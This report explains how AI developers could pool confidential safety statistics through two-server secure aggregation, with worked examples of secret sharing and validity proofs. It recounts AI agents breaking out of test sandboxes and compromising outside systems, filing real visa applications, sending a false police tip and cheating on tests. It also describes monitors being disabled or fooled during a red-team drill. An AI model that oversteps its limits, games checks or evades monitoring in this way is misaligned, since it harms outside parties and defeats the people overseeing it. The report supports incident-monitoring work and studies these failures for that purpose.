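# Pooling confidential AI safety statistics between developers with two-server secure aggregation

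## What AI developers share about safety problems now

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets several organisations learn the sum of their private figures without revealing the individual figures. In the two-server version, each organisation splits its figure into two random-looking pieces and sends one to each of two separately run servers. Each server adds up the pieces it receives. Neither server can read any organisation's figure, and someone must combine the two sums to get the total.

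The companies that train the most capable AI models could use this technique. They hold counts of accidents, close calls and failed safety tests, which they are reluctant to share with rivals or a central body. An industry-wide total could be useful even if nobody saw each company's counts. As of early December 2026, no group of AI developers had announced a pool of this kind. The existing sharing agreements, reporting laws and proposals, most of them less than two years old, all involve someone reading the raw information.

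### Incidents, near misses and evaluation results

The best-known case of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, as Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Developers then quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

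There is no agreed definition of an "incident", although everyone would call the Hugging Face breach one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, as any event that caused real-world harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident in which the harm did not happen. US federal guidance of October 2026 bases its definition on control instead. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an attacker directs,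 for example by planting instructions in text the model reads, do not count.

The number of incidents depends on the definition. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. It instead found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This is probably a near miss under the effects-based definition, but Hoefer observes that it looks a lot like an incident under the federal one. If it is, it's still unclear whether to count it as one incident or twenty. The federal definition is better for counting because it separates incidents from near misses and does not require anyone to have been hurt.

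An evaluation result is the outcome of a test that a developer runs deliberately. For example, a developer might find that an agent tried to leave its sandbox, the sealed test environment, in 3 out of 200 runs. The Hugging Face breach began as an evaluation and ended as an incident, so the two categories can overlap.

### What companies tell one another

The main working channel between developers runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Its scope, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out, is deliberately narrow:

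- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, and the people behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations or improving safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum intends to try the arrangement with other frontier developers. Outsiders can check little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting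 Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of implementation and use unclear, and the Forum's later accounts list the kinds of material shared but not the amounts.

Under this agreement, the people who see the raw facts work for rival companies. A company can tolerate that when it shares a jailbreak, because every developer wants to block jailbreaks and sharing one may reveal little about the company that found it. Sharing a count of its own failures is much harder to accept, and the three categories don't require a member to tell the others how often its agents evaded their controls.

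In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a lead member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, asked for comments on a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to draft it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. The exchange's staff would therefore read each report, affected organisations would receive the parts that concern them, and the public would get a version later. The alliance has more than 100 members, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them when the proposal came out, and without those two the exchange would not have received reports of the episodes that prompted it.

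Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards authority and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It would write the rules for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and decide how outside auditors earn certification. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may still permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, as *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports. It is not settled who would read the incident reports. A regulator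 on the FINRA model would normally read its members' filings itself, but the founding members of this one would also be one another's closest competitors.

### What companies tell governments

Mandatory reporting covers only severe events. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027 with a 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition. By the end of November 2026, no break-out by an AI agent had clearly met that definition.

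In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers still dispute whether OpenAI had to report it, because the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are unsure whether this one was.

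In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think-tank brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara uses the same case to show where these laws fall short. California officials said the breach did not reach the state's threshold. The EU rules led to a notification, but they do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons with one another routinely. The public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, developers, breached companies and government evaluators. Kara makes seven recommendations. Legislators should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and the preservation of specified data. They should pilot safe harbours, which are legal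 protections for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan their fixes, and someone should check that they carry them out and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about near misses. The Forum argues that voluntary channels are better for lower-severity events because broad legal triggers for reporting would make important signals harder to spot and companies warier of sharing early warnings. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in this argument, though it may still be right. None of Kara's seven recommendations concerns pooled counts, which might be easier for governments to obtain than reports because they reveal far less detail.

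No US federal law clearly requires developers to report break-outs, but the White House has been building a disclosure process since October 2026. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", then assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system through which developers would alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A day after the task force's first formal meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the voluntary guidance that defines a control incident. Companies that follow it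 would send reports of their incidents and near misses to those agencies, whose staff would read them in full.

Michael's system was still in development in mid-November. In early December, the six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) accepted deadlines for hiring auditors, forming internal safety teams and adopting minimum standards. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists no deadline for incident reporting. The task force's 120-day window closes in mid-February 2027.

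Singapore's proposal is the most international and the least developed. On 28 October 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot in which interested countries would agree on common incident categories and then explore how to collect and exchange the information securely. He left the pilot to decide what "securely" means. Wong had in mind failures and near misses below existing reporting thresholds, including those that users of the models encounter, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participating governments would presumably see the facts of these incidents.

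These arrangements cover different sets of companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX are among the accord's six signatories but do not belong to the Forum. Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, signed the accord and are part of the planned standards body.

### Why developers keep the numbers to themselves

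Even when companies disclose safety problems, they do so late. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta recount that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Some of the delay has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI, which apologised, had been waiting for its internal investigation to finish. But a developer also has reason to fear at least four audiences.

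Rivals are the most obvious group that could use a developer's safety reports against it. A competitor's sales team could use a failure count to win customers, and with a little context the count also shows how heavily a company tests and where its agents are weak. Regulators can penalize a developer for what it reports. Emil Michael, who is responsible for designing the federal reporting system, has also vowed to use export controls and other tools against developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. Such a threat may lead developers to report, but they will probably disclose only the minimum their lawyers think will be accepted.

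Fear of litigation also discourages disclosure. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The think tank IAPS saw the same reluctance and proposed safe harbours in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The White House seems to have accepted a version of this idea. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised federal agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for twelve months so that companies would report more. Emergent is a software vendor, so its account of the terms deserves some caution. Relief from regulators would not by itself stop a private lawsuit.

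Investors may also discourage developers from sharing this data, though their influence is harder to document. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has reason to dislike a bad quarterly safety figure appearing without its competitors' figures for comparison.

A raw count of incidents also makes developers look worse for monitoring more carefully. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic detected it only in late September. A company that never looked would have recorded nothing. The developer with the best monitoring may therefore report the highest count and have the most to lose by publishing alone.

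### The trusted central party

The simplest remedy is for one trusted body to see every developer's figures and publish only the totals. This needs no cryptography, and the body can call a developer about a figure that looks odd and correct mistakes. Any more complex scheme needs an advantage over this one that justifies the added complexity.

A body that holds every developer's figures in one place is vulnerable because one intruder or careless employee can leak them all at once, and in 2026 AI agents themselves broke into companies. The body may also misuse figures collected for safety statistics by passing them to officials who want them for enforcement or political ends, and this can happen without anyone breaking a formal rule. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, reported that officials at the Commerce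 Department's centre for testing advanced AI, a nominally independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Legal seizure is harder to guard against, because a court can order a central party to hand over its records even if it promised confidentiality in good faith. Finally, a member may gain undue influence over the central party. A developer that funds it, lends it staff or helps choose its chief executive could see competitors' figures, or could skew the definition of an incident to make its own count look better. The planned standards authority would face that suspicion from the start, since three of the largest developers are founding it.

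With two servers, no single organization holds the figures, so a thief or a court would have to get data from both servers to see them. It is less clear whether any two operators could be independent enough for this to make the figures safer.

### Six developers in one quarter

The developers and numbers in this example are invented. Six companies, A to F, each count their control incidents and agent-hours over one quarter. One agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

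| Developer | Incidents | Agent-hours (millions) | Incidents per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| F | 9 | 13 | 0.69 |
| **Total** | **23** | **40** | **0.575** |

A pool would publish only the last row, and each developer could privately compare its own rate with it. The other rows show why no developer wants to publish first. F has the most incidents and would get the worst headline, even though its agents worked the most hours and its rate is slightly lower than C's. C would presumably prefer to publish its count, which is lower than F's.

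B's zero looks best but is the least informative entry. At the pooled rate, 2 million agent-hours would produce 2 × 0.575 = 1.15 incidents on average. If incidents occur independently, B would have about a 32 per cent chance (e^(−1.15)) of reporting none for the quarter even if it were no safer than the average developer.

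## Which safety figures could be added up, and what the totals would show

The six companies' figures in that example can be added up meaningfully because they share a definition and a reporting period and have a denominator, which measures how many chances the event had to happen. In this report, a figure that meets these conditions is called a poolable statistic. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that requires analysts to state all of this in one question: among a given group with a given exposure, how many events of a given kind occurred per period? In the example, the question is how many control incidents occurred per quarter during the hours that the developers' agents worked.

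Much of what developers know about safety doesn't fit the template. An incident narrative explains what happened and why, and explanations can't be added together. A threat indicator, such as an attacker's network address or the text of a jailbreak, is useful only to someone who receives that exact item. A model's score on a public benchmark is a number, but it describes one model on one fixed test, covers no period of time, and usually needs no protection because it is already public.

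Public incident counts usually come without the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use goes wrong. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise in this raw count as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds usage growing substantially faster. That would mean incidents are falling relative to usage, although the comparison rests on three annual data points and an incident index that counts near misses together with harms.

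Even with better databases, outsiders can't work out how often incidents happen, because public records depend on who chooses to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) takes more of its entries from a single independent research site than from any other source, and warns that none of its counts estimates how common incidents are. Developers have both incident logs and usage figures, so by pooling their data they could calculate a rate that nobody else can.

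### Incidents per million agent-hours

Each developer submits its incident count and agent-hours separately, and the pooled rate is total incidents divided by total agent-hours, which gave 0.575 in the example. Averaging the six companies' own rates would give 0.45 instead, because B's 2 million hours would count as much as F's 13 million.

A developer's safety team could use the pooled rate as a rough benchmark. C had 7 incidents in 10 million hours, so its rate of 0.70 per million hours is above the pooled rate of 0.575. At the pooled rate, C would expect 5.75 incidents, and chance alone would produce 7 or more in about 35 per cent of quarters. C therefore has a reason to check its logs but little reason to redesign its controls.

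Governments and insurers would care more about the trend. If the next quarter brought 30 incidents in 60 million hours, the count would have risen by 30 per cent while the rate fell to 0.50. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring, since existing safeguards seem to be working. With 46 incidents in the same hours, the rate would be 0.77 and the pattern "escalating", for which they recommend an urgent search for causes and possibly regulation. They recommend targeted protection when exposure shrinks but each exposure becomes more harmful, and perhaps nothing new when neither exposure nor the harm per exposure is increasing.

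Data from a single quarter would rarely be enough to support such a decision. If incidents occur independently, a count of 23 is consistent with an underlying rate between about 0.36 and 0.86 (a 95 per cent interval), and even a rise from 0.575 to 0.77 could be due to chance. A pool of six developers would probably need at least a year of totals before officials could act on a moderate change.

Some agent-hours are also more dangerous than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that hacking evaluations are unusually likely to produce break-outs, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times with some safeguards reduced. Suppose hacking tests produce 5 incidents per million hours and all other work produces 0.25. A developer that spends 10 per cent of its agent-hours on hacking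 tests would report a rate of 0.73, and one that spends 5 per cent would report 0.49, even if their agents behaved identically on each kind of work.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their test mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving was switched off during a test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting rates look comparable but aren't, because companies chose different vehicles, routes and conditions, and the reports left out simulation, private roads and some testing outside the state. The AI pool would have the same problem. It could avoid part of it by keeping separate totals for hacking evaluations, other tests, internal use and customers' use, but each total would then rest on fewer incidents and be noisier.

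### The number of developers that have seen a behaviour

Each developer answers yes or no to a question such as "Has one of your agents reached the internet from a test environment that you believed was closed?" The pooled total is the number of developers that answered yes.

The developers most likely to use the total are those that answered no. One company has already acted on another's experience. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking evaluations and discovered that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure contained far more information than a yes, but a total of "four out of six" would still give the other two companies a good reason to search their own runs, and no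 company would have to be the first to disclose an incident.

The total would help people who design evaluations judge what causes a behaviour. If only one of six developers has seen it, the cause may be a quirk of that company's training, but if five have, the cause is more likely something they share. The shared cause could be the test setup rather than the models. All of Anthropic's break-outs of this type happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left it open.

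The denominator for this figure is the number of developers that searched. "Four of six" is much more reassuring if the other two companies searched and found nothing than if they never searched. Developers should therefore report both whether they searched and whether they found anything, and agree on what counts as a search. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for outside investigators.

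METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, already does something similar as a trusted central party. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff non-public information about their models and monitoring. METR published industry-wide findings and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Its catalogue of incidents includes two that companies shared anonymously. The companies could redact what they liked and leave without a public announcement, and terms like these may be necessary to get them to take part.

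### Failure rates on a shared evaluation

If every developer ran the same test, the pool could publish how many developers fell into each range of failure rates. This would be better than publishing an average. Suppose agents try to escape the sandbox in 1 per cent of runs at five companies and 31 per cent at a sixth. The average is 6 per cent, which is not close to any company's rate, whereas the distribution shows five companies in the lowest range and one far above it.

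The sixth company would recognise itself and learn that its problem is unusual in the industry. A standards body could set a pass mark that most developers already meet, and the test's designers would learn whether the test still separates good systems from bad ones.

The developers would have to agree on much more than the list of tasks. In Anthropic's simulation of the worst of its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic could honestly report either figure unless the rules specified which model to test.

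Safeguards also change the result. Anthropic's models were running without their usual protections against hacking when the original incidents occurred. When the company checked the three main incidents against its existing classifiers, which are programs that screen what a model reads and does, it found that one set would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two. A company that tests the model without safeguards would therefore record three failures, while one that tests the model as customers receive it might record one or none. The pool's rules would also have to set the number of attempts and the time limit, since those runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

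Someone also has to decide which failures to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own capability tests. It had found more than 100 solutions in those tests that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it chose the ones it thought most interesting. Another evaluator with the same transcripts could have reported more than five times as many cases from those tests.

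Developers differ just as widely in what they publish. Of the 24 incidents that METR found in public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues alongside its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

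### The share of incidents that monitoring catches

Monitoring systems check what agents do and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Regulators could use the share of incidents these systems catch to judge how far to trust the other figures. If monitoring catches half of all incidents and is the only way developers find them, the 23 incidents in the example imply a true total of about 46. The reported rate could fall because agents became safer or because monitoring caught a smaller share of incidents.

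OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions for five months, and IT Brief UK reports that it flagged every case employees had separately reported, plus others they had not. That is a good result, but it doesn't show what share of all incidents the monitor caught, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The monitor also raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by staff deliberately provoking the agents, so a pool would have to separate these tests from real incidents.

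Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody found. If a monitor finds *m* incidents, staff independently find *s*, and *b* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *m* × *s* / *b*. For example, if the monitor finds 40, staff find 10 and 8 are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 10 / 8 = 50 incidents, of which the monitor caught 80 per cent. In OpenAI's case, the monitor found every incident that staff found, so *b* equals *s* and the formula would imply that the monitor caught everything. The formula is valid only if the two methods miss different things, which is doubtful because an agent that deceives a monitor may well deceive a person too. One group of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

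Planted incidents are a better basis, because the tester knows how many there were. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If every developer ran an agreed set of such drills, the pool could add up the drills and the detections. Companies could use the result to decide how much to spend on monitoring, although it would measure performance only against tricks that somebody had thought of.

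### When developers count differently

Suppose the pool's rules call for a count of "incidents" without defining the term. Developer D includes its 12 near misses from last quarter and submits 13 instead of 1, while the others submit only control incidents. The total rises from 23 to 35 and the pooled rate from 0.575 to 0.875.

C and F have the highest true rates in the group, 0.70 and 0.69, yet both now conclude that they are safer than average. If D rereads the rules next quarter and stops counting near misses, the pooled rate will drop by about a third even if no agent behaves any better. A trusted central party would see D's rate of 4.33 and ask D to explain it. In a two-server pool nobody else sees D's figure, so even without deliberate misreporting, a misreading of the rules could go unnoticed for years.

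Twelve near misses per incident may even be a low assumption. In hospitals, according to a summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 82 per cent of safety events cause no injury, and estimates put near misses at 300 times the number of harmful events. If anything like that ratio holds for AI agents, one developer that includes near misses could report more events than the other five combined.

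The federal definitions solve part of the problem by separating incidents from near misses. However, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) counts only "significant" uninstructed actions, tells each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leaves common scores to future work. Two companies could both follow the guidance and still differ on which events count as incidents. Older records may not match the guidance at all. NIST's earlier working categories divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm resulting from their use or failure. A company that kept its logs that way would include attacks that the new definition leaves out, and might omit an escape that harmed nobody. The Frontier Model Forum argues for precise reporting rules on the grounds that companies will interpret vague definitions differently and their data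 will no longer be comparable.

Even within a single company, the choice of what to count and what to divide by can change the answer enormously. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. After it found the fourth incident it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and found no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven separate runs, because four runs of one model had attacked the same target. Anthropic published the counts, and the rates follow by division:

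| Events counted | Transcripts searched | Events per million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,000 | 21.3 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million | 0.0083 |
| 7 runs | 481 million | 0.0146 |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, though both searches used valid denominators. The smaller set contains runs in which a break-out was thought possible, while the larger includes a great many in which it probably wasn't. If one developer divided by the smaller set and another by the larger, the pooled result would be meaningless.

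Developers would also need to agree on which date to use when counting incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that public databases typically record an incident by its report date, which can fall days to months after the event, and corrects for this delay before looking for a trend. If developers count by date of detection, the incidents found in August's searches make the third quarter look dangerous, even if they happened earlier. Counting by date of occurrence is more accurate, but old totals then have to be revised when earlier incidents are found, and a revision might reveal which company had found one.

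### What a sum leaves out

Safety engineers learn mostly from causes and details, which a sum leaves out. This is a serious objection to pooling statistics, and Anthropic's incidents illustrate it. On 30 July the company described the first three as closer to operational failures, because someone had left an internet connection open and the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. After reading the models' reasoning more closely and rerunning parts of the episodes with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

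An operational failure calls for a better-sealed test environment, while a reckless model also needs different training. The count was three under both accounts, so a pooled total would not have changed. GovAI likewise says that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach, though limited, produced concrete lessons about what developers must change.

Voluntary narrative reports are a poor guide to how often controls fail, because people seldom report the controls that worked. Hoefer hopes that a large enough collection of reports will show which control failures recur and which alarming events rarely lead to harm, but identifying recurrent failures requires knowing their frequency. A company with the resources to fix one of two weaknesses this year needs to know which is more common. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed safety practitioners in government, industry and academia,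 who consistently wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe.

Older safety fields have used both kinds of evidence. The same paper credits systematic incident monitoring with improvements in aviation, nuclear power, drug safety and healthcare, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rates. The two kinds are easier to separate for self-driving cars. US regulators collect individual crash reports, which alert them to events worth investigating. Lin and colleagues explain that these reports cannot show whether one system is riskier than another, because several may describe the same crash and none is adjusted for miles driven. A study of 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles needed the company's own mileage data to compare the cars' crash rate with benchmarks for human drivers. However, an engineer can't use such a rate to work out why a particular car crashed.

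A pool could preserve a little of the narrative detail about incidents by counting their causes. Developers would sort each incident under an agreed heading, such as "misconfigured environment" or "agent disregarded evidence of real-world effects", and the pool would publish a total for each heading. This works only for causes somebody has already named, and an incident may turn out to be under the wrong heading. Anthropic would presumably have filed its three incidents under "misconfigured environment" in July and moved at least one later.

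The number of developers that have seen a behaviour is probably the easiest of the four figures to act on, because it can give people a reason to look for the missing details. If a company learns that four of its peers have seen agents escape in a particular way, it can search its own logs and ask through the Frontier Model Forum what caused the escapes.

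## How two servers add up numbers that neither can read

Totals, rates, histograms and counts of developers all come from adding up a number, or a short list of numbers, that each developer supplies. Each developer splits its numbers between the two servers, a method cryptographers call additive secret sharing. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) turned this method into a system for collecting statistics from devices such as phones and cars, some of which may send faulty or dishonest data. The protocols now being standardised build on that system.

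### Splitting a count into two shares

The arithmetic wraps round, like the hours on a clock. Arithmetic modulo 101 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Anything larger becomes its remainder after division by 101, so 124 becomes 23. Negative numbers wrap round the other way, so −26 becomes 75.

Company F had 9 incidents. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 35, and sends it to server 1. It then works out what it must add to 35 to get 9. The answer is −26, or 75 modulo 101, and F sends that to server 2. The other five companies do the same with their own random numbers:

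| Developer | Incidents (secret) | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 57 | 48 |
| B | 0 | 13 | 88 |
| C | 7 | 90 | 18 |
| D | 1 | 22 | 80 |
| E | 2 | 64 | 39 |
| F | 9 | 35 | 75 |
| **Sum modulo 101** | **23** | **79** | **45** |

Server 1 adds up its column and gets 281, which is 79 modulo 101. Server 2 gets 348, which reduces to 45. Each passes its sum to the collector, who adds 79 and 45 to get 124, which reduces to 23. Adding down the columns first gives the same total as adding across the rows first, so nobody has to put a row back together.

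The true total has to be smaller than the modulus. If the six companies' incidents had totaled 110, the collector would have read 9. Real systems avoid this error by using moduli of about 2^64 or more.

### Why one share reveals nothing

Server 1 receives only the share 35 from F. If F had 9 incidents, the missing share is 75. If F had none, the missing share is 66, and if it had 50, the missing share is 15. Exactly one missing share fits each possible count, and F drew the 35 at random without regard to its count, so the 35 is no evidence of what the count is.

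Server 2 learns nothing either, even though F calculated the 75 from its count. F would also have sent 75 if it had had no incidents and drawn 26, or 50 incidents and drawn 76, and each draw has the same 1 in 101 chance. More computing power wouldn't help, because the share does not contain the information. By contrast, an attacker with enough computing power could in principle break ordinary encryption.

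The secrecy depends on using new random numbers each quarter. Suppose F had 12 incidents the next quarter and reused the random number 35. Server 2 would receive 78, and its operator could subtract last quarter's 75 to find that F's count had risen by 3. The secrecy also depends on the numbers wrapping around. If the shares were ordinary positive numbers that added up to 9, a share of 7 would reveal that F had at least 7 incidents.

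### How one bad submission ruins the total

Suppose company D sends server 2 the number 59 instead of 80. Its two shares now add up to 81, which is −20 modulo 101. Server 2's sum falls from 45 to 24, so the collector adds 79 and 24 to get 103, which is 2 modulo 101. The pool then announces 2 incidents for the quarter instead of 23.

Neither server could have noticed, because 59 looks just as random as 80. A software bug could do the same damage as a deliberate attack. With six developers, somebody would probably suspect a total of 2, but the servers couldn't find out whose submission was wrong without recombining shares, which they promised not to do.

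### Proving that a hidden number is allowed

In Prio, every contributor must attach a validity proof. The servers check it together and learn only whether the hidden number is allowed.

The rules are written as a validity circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications that everyone knows in advance. For a yes-or-no answer *x*, coded as 1 or 0, the circuit computes *x*(*x* − 1). When the modulus is a prime number such as 101, a product is zero only if one of its factors is, so the circuit gives 0 for the two permitted answers and a nonzero result for any other number. (Prio3 uses this convention, while in the 2017 paper a valid number gives 1.) For a count from 0 to 15, the developer submits the count together with its four binary digits. The circuit checks that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and 8, add up to the count.

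Each server can add shares, or multiply them by a known constant, without communicating with the other. It cannot multiply two hidden numbers on its own, because the product of two sums is not the sum of the products. The proof therefore deals only with the multiplications. There are *M* of them, where *M* is 1 for the yes-or-no answer and 4 for the count.

Take a developer that answers yes, so that *x* = 1. The only multiplication in the circuit has the inputs 1 and 0.

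1. The developer draws two random numbers, say 30 and 12, and constructs two straight lines. The line *f* has the value 30 at 0 and the first input, 1, at 1, so *f*(*t*) = 30 − 29*t*. The line *g* has the value 12 at 0 and the second input, 0, at 1, so *g*(*t*) = 12 − 12*t*. It multiplies them to get *h*(*t*) = 57 + 100*t* + 45*t*² modulo 101. The value of *h* at 1 is the output of the multiplication, here 0.
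2. The developer splits *x*, the two random numbers and the three coefficients of *h* into shares, and sends one set to each server.
3. Each server works out its own shares of *f* and *g* from its shares of *x* and of the random numbers. The developer never sends *f* and *g* directly, so it can't supply lines that belong to a different answer.
4. The servers pick a random point *r*, say 3, and test whether *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*) = *h*(*r*). Here *f*(3) is 44 and *g*(3) is 77. Their product, 3,388, is 55 modulo 101, and *h*(3) is also 55. The servers do this on shares and see only whether the difference between the two sides is zero.
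5. The servers combine their shares of the circuit's output, *h*(1). It is 0, so they accept the submission.

Suppose the developer submits 5 instead of 0 or 1. The multiplication's inputs are 5 and 4, and its correct output is 20. To pass step 5, the developer has to forge an *h* whose value at 1 is 0, for example 57 + 46*t* + 99*t*². With the same random numbers, *f*(3) × *g*(3) is 35 but the forged *h*(3) is 76, so the servers reject the submission.

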